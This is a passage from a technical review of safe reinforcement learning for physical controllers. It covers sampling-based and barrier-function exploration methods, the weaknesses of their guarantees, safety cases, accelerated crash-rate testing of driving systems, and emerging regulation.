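Finding the worst model in $\mathcal{F}$ exactly is usually too hard. SBSRL, a method by Vignola and colleagues, instead draws $M$ random models at the start and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened cost limit in every one. As data arrive, it trims these models to keep them within the error bars.

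SBSRL treats exploration as another constraint, which requires the total uncertainty along the predicted path to exceed a threshold. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this constraint, the controller does not deviate from it to explore. If no safe policy meets the constraint, little remains to learn and exploration stops.

The safety proof needs at least one sampled model to be within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics at every state and action. Let $n$ be the number of state variables, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $C$ the largest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. If the initial safe policy stays below the cost limit by a margin $\Delta$, the proof requires

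$$\zeta < \frac{\sigma_w\,\Delta}{\sqrt{n}\,H^2\,C}, \qquad M \gtrsim \log\frac{1}{\delta}\;\exp\!\Big(n\big(\tfrac12 B^2+\varphi(\zeta)\big)\Big)$$

Here $B$ bounds how far the true dynamics can differ from the engineer's initial model, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that no sample is close enough. $\varphi$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With four state variables, 100 steps, a noise level of 0.1, and $C$ and $\Delta$ both equal to 1, $\zeta$ must be below 0.000005. Even if the inner bracket were only 5, which is optimistic for such a small $\zeta$, the proof would require about 1.5 billion samples for 95% confidence.

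Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples. They acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large but report that far fewer were enough in practice. In five runs each on a simulated pendulum and a simulated pole on a cart, SBSRL met the cost limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model broke it on both tasks. These runs used a faster sampling method that the theorem doesn't cover. In a separate comparison, the method that the theorem covers also produced no violations with 30 samples.

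One likely reason so few samples work is that a sampled model can protect the plant without matching it, as long as the model is at least as dangerous. Suppose the engineer draws 30 values of $a$ uniformly at random between 1.1 and 1.3. If the true value is 1.2, the chance that at least one sample is within 0.00001 of it is about 0.3%, but the chance that all 30 are below it is only about one in a billion. If the true value were 1.29, all 30 would be too low about 21% of the time. Thirty samples can therefore be more than enough for a typical plant but too few for one near the dangerous end of the engineer's plausible range.

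Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL on a race car like the one used for SOOPER. They replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, because the controller's input combined several past measurements into 45 numbers. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 steps of data, and the car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. The average energy lost in hitting the tyres stayed within its limit, which allowed light contact, while a version that relied on the networks' average prediction lost more.

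### Starting without a safe policy

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start with a random policy instead. Their method, KBSE, learns a policy together with a barrier function $B$. Unlike the barrier functions in the previous section, $B$ is low at the start and high in unsafe states. If $B$ starts at no more than $\eta$, is at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state and rises by at most $c$ per step on average, then over $H$ steps

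$$P(\text{the plant reaches an unsafe state}) \;\le\; \frac{\eta+cH}{\nu}$$

The bound follows from stopping each run when it first becomes unsafe. The average final value of $B$ is then at most $\eta+cH$. In every unsafe run $B$ ends at $\nu$ or more, and it never ends below zero in any run, so the share of unsafe runs is at most $(\eta+cH)/\nu$. With $\eta=0.02$, $c=0.0001$, $\nu=1$ and 1,000 steps, the bound is 12%.

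KBSE estimates $c$ from data, but it changes the policy's action only when the plant is already in an unsafe state. It then fits a linear model to the last 500 steps and looks for a similar action that should bring the plant back. In simulated training, this led to many violations:

| Simulated task | Training steps | Violations | Certified probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 200,000 | 24 | at least 97.2% |
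| Weak car on a hill | 50,000 | 342 | at least 57.2% |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | at least 87.2% |
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | at least 64.3% |
| Hopping robot | 600,000 | 5,250 | at least 95.8% |
| Two-legged walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | at least 91.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 600,000 | 105,113 | at least 72.9% |

The four-legged robot was unsafe in more than one training step out of six. Majumdar and colleagues say that violations became significantly less frequent later in training, but this was not true of every task. On the pendulum and hill tasks, the first 90% of violations occurred over about 82% of the training time, close to the 90% expected if they were spread evenly.

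The finished policies were much better. In tests, the four-legged robot had no violations and earned about four times as much reward as the best rival method. KBSE therefore looks useful for training in a simulator, but it does not make exploration safe on a real machine.

The certificate also has a gap because the theorem only requires that some action in each state keep the rise in $B$ small, while the safety bound requires this of the actions the learned policy takes.

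### What safe exploration cannot reach

Methods that guarantee safety from the first trial need some prior knowledge. If $a$ in the small plant could be as large as 13, the plant could move from 0.1 to 1.05 in one step, even with full control and no disturbance. Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge generally ill-posed.

This is less of an obstacle for plants already in service, because they usually have a working controller and records of safe settings. Lazic and colleagues used such records to limit exploration in a data centre. For a new machine, the engineer needs either a simulator with a trustworthy error bound or a period of supervised trials.

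A learner may also never discover some safe behaviour. Suppose a pump shakes dangerously at 40 to 60 revolutions per second but runs safely above and below that range. A learner that starts at 30 and changes the speed in small, provably safe steps can approach 40 but will never try 70. The optimality results for ActSafe and SBSRL cover only policies that the learner can reach from the starting ones through a series of safe policies. An engineer who knows that 70 is safe can add it to the starting set.

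The methods also need to restart the plant between episodes, so someone has to put the race car back each time. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, build this requirement into their method, which tries a control only if the plant is likely both to stay safe and to end in a state from which it can restart. They note that drones and driving robots can usually restart, but a batch chemical reactor often can't once irreversible reactions have begun.

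At the theoretical rates Brogat-Motte and colleagues give for sufficiently smooth dynamics, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of controls to test by eight and the number of runs per control by 512, so the total number of runs increases by a factor of about 4,100. They tested the method on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane.

### When the error bars are wrong

All these guarantees depend on the error bars containing the true values. Suppose the small plant is at 0.5 and a disturbance of −0.15 arrives, larger in size than the 0.1 maximum the engineer assumed. The measurement puts $a$ between 0.7 and 1.1. Combined with the original range of 1.1 to 1.3, this leaves only $a = 1.1$, for which the whole safe set would be recoverable. The controller would then treat 0.95 as a safe state to visit, but from there the worst disturbances within the assumed limit can drive the plant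 out of the safe set in two steps.

More data might not correct the mistake. In their theoretical form, ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL keep only models that agree with the error bars from every episode so far, so a wrongly excluded model never returns. The theory also assumes that the dynamics stay the same. If a car's tyres wear, old measurements may rule out the model that has become correct.

Small errors in the statistics matter too. Majumdar and colleagues claim 99.999% confidence for their certificates, but their own formula gives only about 99.3% for the error margin they used.

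Neural networks make the error bars harder to justify. A Gaussian process becomes impractical with large data sets because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so a hundred times as much data takes about a million times as long. The usual replacement is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data, whose disagreement serves as the error bar. But where data are sparse, the networks can all make the same mistake, and the error bar would then be too small. Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems for Gaussian processes do not apply to their ensemble version.

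The race-car results are therefore only experimental evidence. Even if all 225 learning episodes in SBSRL's three repetitions stayed within the cost limit, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.3% of such episodes exceed it. Even the full theorems for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL limit only the expected cost of an episode, as any CMDP constraint does. Both race-car papers leave guarantees for individual states to future work.

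## What evidence can justify putting a learned controller into service?

A proof about a learning controller applies to a model, so someone still has to show that the real plant, its sensors and its operating conditions match that model. For example, the recoverable set of 0.75 for the small plant assumes that disturbances never exceed 0.1. Suppose an engineer records 10,000 disturbances, about 17 minutes of operation at ten steps a second, and none exceeds 0.1. The engineer can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 disturbances exceed 0.1, which could still mean one every five or six minutes.

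The proof is still useful because disturbances are much easier to study than crashes. An engineer can measure disturbances at every step, and may also know a physical reason why they can't exceed a certain size. But the proof can only be one part of the argument for putting the controller into service.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with each step supported by evidence such as proofs, simulations or hardware tests. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for systems that learn from labelled examples.

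Their case study is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. The first stage, scoping, sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The second stage translates these into requirements for the learned component, which are the same here because the policy fully controls the vehicle.

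The third stage of ordinary AMLAS produces data sets. A reinforcement learner generates its own data, so in AMLAS-RL this stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. Any simulator used for training must reproduce the real dynamics and cover the conditions of use. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they work.

The fourth stage is learning. The developers rewarded the policy for getting closer to the destination and penalised it for collisions and time in unsafe zones. In the fifth stage, the verification team tested the result:

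| Test | Reached destination | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 in any mission | at most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Simplified model built from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

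The policy missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the third stage. The sixth stage, which tests the policy inside the complete delivery system, never took place.

The passing results are also weaker evidence than they appear. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a 95% interval of about 56.5% to 65.1%. The policy would have needed to succeed in about 63.6% of trials to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the tests give only an average of 15.5 steps, which could include many missions with more than 20.

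The problem with the formal check is that its formulas swap the paper's codes for a collision (2) and a successful arrival (3). As printed, they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the team checked the intended property, but the error shows that a correct proof can still establish the wrong property.

The study also does not address the sim-to-real gap. The vehicle existed only in the simulator, so the simulator was accurate by definition. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

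### Making rare failures frequent

Direct testing takes too long when failures are rare, even in a simulator. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the tests and then corrects for this in the result. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a sequence of traffic events $x$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests. After $n$ tests, the estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

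where $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one trip in 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of those trips and in no others. The true rate is one crash per million trips, so an engineer would need about 100 million ordinary simulated trips to see 100 crashes. If the simulated car ahead brakes hard in half of all trips instead, 20,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. The engineer counts each as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ of a crash, so the estimate is still one per million but takes 5,000 times fewer trips.

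The method can give a misleading estimate if the tests concentrate on the wrong danger. Suppose the policy also crashes in one of every 100,000 trips without hard braking, perhaps while merging. The true rate is then about 11 per million. Only 10,000 of the test trips have no hard braking, so about nine times in ten the engineer sees no such crash and still estimates one per million. Otherwise the estimate is at least 100 per million. The estimates are right on average, but most are about one-eleventh of the true rate.

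Deciding which events to make more frequent in the simulation is therefore the hard part, especially in traffic with many vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning to decide. Their simulated drivers normally behave like people in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a threatening manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Training rewards the network for choices that make the estimated crash rate less variable.

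Crashes are too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to work well here, so the researchers train only on the time steps when a crash is close. They compared the two approaches on a simpler task, in which the network only had to make the tested car crash. The network learned to raise the crash rate when they discarded 99.3% of the time steps, but not when they trained it with the same algorithm on all of them.

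On a 400-metre stretch of simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million direct tests, compared with 91,000 tests using the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million direct tests, and the two methods gave the same rates for different types of crash, within the precision of the tests.

They then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two tracks with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the required precision. The researchers calculated that direct testing would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track to reach the same precision, over 100,000 times as many. Nobody could run that many, so the track results could not be checked against direct tests.

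Some of the same researchers have since developed the method into a test that an independent body could run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied it to Autoware on a simulated urban route. They estimated about three crashes per 1,000 miles from about 3,500 laps, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. Autoware also passed only 6 of 14 tests of specific skills. It collided in 79% of cases when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk.

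The tests also found faults that the developers could fix. In one small roundabout, the car sometimes got stuck after another vehicle edged into its path, but only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. The Autoware team corrected this fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

That fault also raises doubts about the 14 skill tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a car that passes one case as safe in similar cases, and sets the chance of a hidden failure among them to zero. The tests could easily miss a fault that depends on exact positions. A small number of tests provides even weaker evidence. A Tesla passed all ten track tests that the researchers gave it, but a car that fails one such test in five would also pass all ten about 11% of the time.

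### What the estimate inherits from its traffic model

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result of direct testing in the same simulated traffic. If real drivers brake hard ten times as often as simulated ones, the engineer in the braking example will still estimate one crash per million trips when the true rate is ten. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

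In Liu and colleagues' traffic model, simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in crash records for real drivers in Michigan. Simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and the rates agree partly because the researchers adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the mix of crashes was close to the real one. Crashes between human drivers are also weak evidence of how people react to a driverless car.

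The estimate leaves out some causes of crashes. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so none of its crashes could result from failing to detect them. Feng and colleagues varied traffic and road layout but not the weather. For now, such tests seem more useful for finding faults and comparing versions of a policy than for predicting its crash rate on real roads.

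### What regulators ask for

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also have their safety management audited, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor vehicles after release. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on these measures and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. A learned policy that nobody can prove safe could therefore qualify if the manufacturer makes a convincing case with other evidence.

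The rules are not yet in force in every country that supported them. One part, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027. The other part is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country must put into effect through its own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

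China has its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In the United States, the road-safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs lists 31 July 2027 as the closing date for comments. Developers can already use UL 4600, a standard for assessing the safety case for an autonomous vehicle.

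Rules for grids put more weight on human control. The EU's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in operating the electricity supply as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. In North America, mandatory reliability standards require certified human operators at the real-time controls of the transmission grid, which suits a learned policy that advises operators better than one that acts alone.

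Qualification of printed parts usually depends on a fixed process. NASA's standard for printed spaceflight hardware, NASA-STD-6030, requires manufacturers to qualify a process and then lock it. A controller that changes the laser power during a print is hard to reconcile with this requirement. A manufacturer might be able to qualify the controller and its limits as part of the process, but would then have to repeat at least some of the qualification after retraining the controller.

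### Limits on authority

The safety case is much easier to make if the learned controller has less authority. For example, it can advise an operator instead of acting on its own, as GridOptions does at TenneT. The operator needs time to judge the advice, and would not have had it during the Iberian blackout, when the grid collapsed within 24 seconds.

Another option is to let the learned controller make only small corrections to a conventional one. Suppose a neural network may add up to 0.05 in either direction to the small plant's rule $u = -0.9x$. Like the probing signal in the section on stability, this counts as an extra disturbance, so the plant settles within about $0.15/0.7 \approx 0.21$ of zero instead of 0.14. This bound holds for any network, including a badly trained one, because the total control in that band stays just below the limit of 0.25. However, keeping the corrections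 small also limits how much a good network can improve control.

A fallback, in which a conventional system takes over when a measurement crosses a safety threshold, gives the learned controller more freedom. Ullrich and colleagues note that this approach works for many kinds of AI system but limits what they can do. A fallback that simply stops the car is not always safe, as the crash around the Waymo on US 101 showed. China's standard requires some automated cars to be able to change lanes while bringing themselves to a safe state.

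### What happens after retraining

Many safety cases assume that the policy does not change in service, so engineers freeze the network's weights, collect data while it runs, and retrain it offline. Freezing keeps the test results valid for the frozen version, but the plant can drift away from the conditions in which the policy was tested.

Retraining a policy means reviewing part of the safety case again. The list of hazards and the safety requirements usually still apply, but test results for the old policy may not. A proof that covers any policy, such as the one for small corrections or for a safety filter, holds as long as the plant still meets the proof's assumptions.

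Accelerated testing makes it easier to check each new version. Liu and colleagues' 3,500 laps took about 936 hours, spread over several computers. But if developers keep retraining and testing until a policy passes, that policy may still fall short of the requirement. Suppose the requirement is a 60% success rate and a policy's true rate is 58%. It has about a one in five chance of reaching 60% in 500 random trials. If the developers submit ten versions with the same true rate, the chance that at least one passes is close to 90%. The verification team therefore needs to count the failed attempts and require a larger margin or more trials.

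Regulators have not settled how to handle updates. According to working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed auditing how a manufacturer develops, tests and changes its AI, so that model updates would not need new approval. Requiring approval for every update could delay important fixes. However, a well-run process can still produce a bad controller, so the proposal seems reasonable only if each new version must also pass tests that its developers did not design.

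Updates are especially hard to assess in end-to-end systems, where a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. In the same set of papers, Japan says it is hard to see how such systems decide and to trace the cause of an accident. For the same reason, an engineer who retrains one to handle roundabouts better can't easily show that its behaviour at crossings hasn't changed.

### Is a good record enough?

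Field evidence has an advantage over proofs and simulations because it includes sensor faults, strange behaviour by other people and everything else that a model leaves out. Waymo's record over 271 million miles is stronger evidence about its cars than any current theorem could be. Some engineers might therefore argue that a good enough record makes other evidence unnecessary.

But no such record exists when a company must decide whether to remove the driver for the first time. Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses its safety case to judge whether its system is ready. The record is also weaker evidence about a new city or a heavily revised policy.

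Requiring a full mathematical proof of safety would be too strict for cars, because it would keep every camera-based policy off the road, including ones that could prevent most serious crashes. A gradual release makes more sense, with a safety case before each step and enough monitoring to detect a higher crash rate than expected and stop the release.

For a grid, field evidence comes far too slowly. Twenty years without a major blackout would show, with 95% confidence, only that major blackouts happen less than about once every seven years. A policy that can switch lines by itself therefore needs strong guarantees about its commands before it goes into service, even if those guarantees cover only part of what could go wrong.

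Statistical evidence is easiest to gather for metal 3D printers, because a manufacturer can cut parts open. If 300 randomly chosen parts contain no serious pores, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of parts made the same way do. The test would have to be repeated for a very different shape or a retrained controller, but it would only use up metal, not risk injuries or blackouts.
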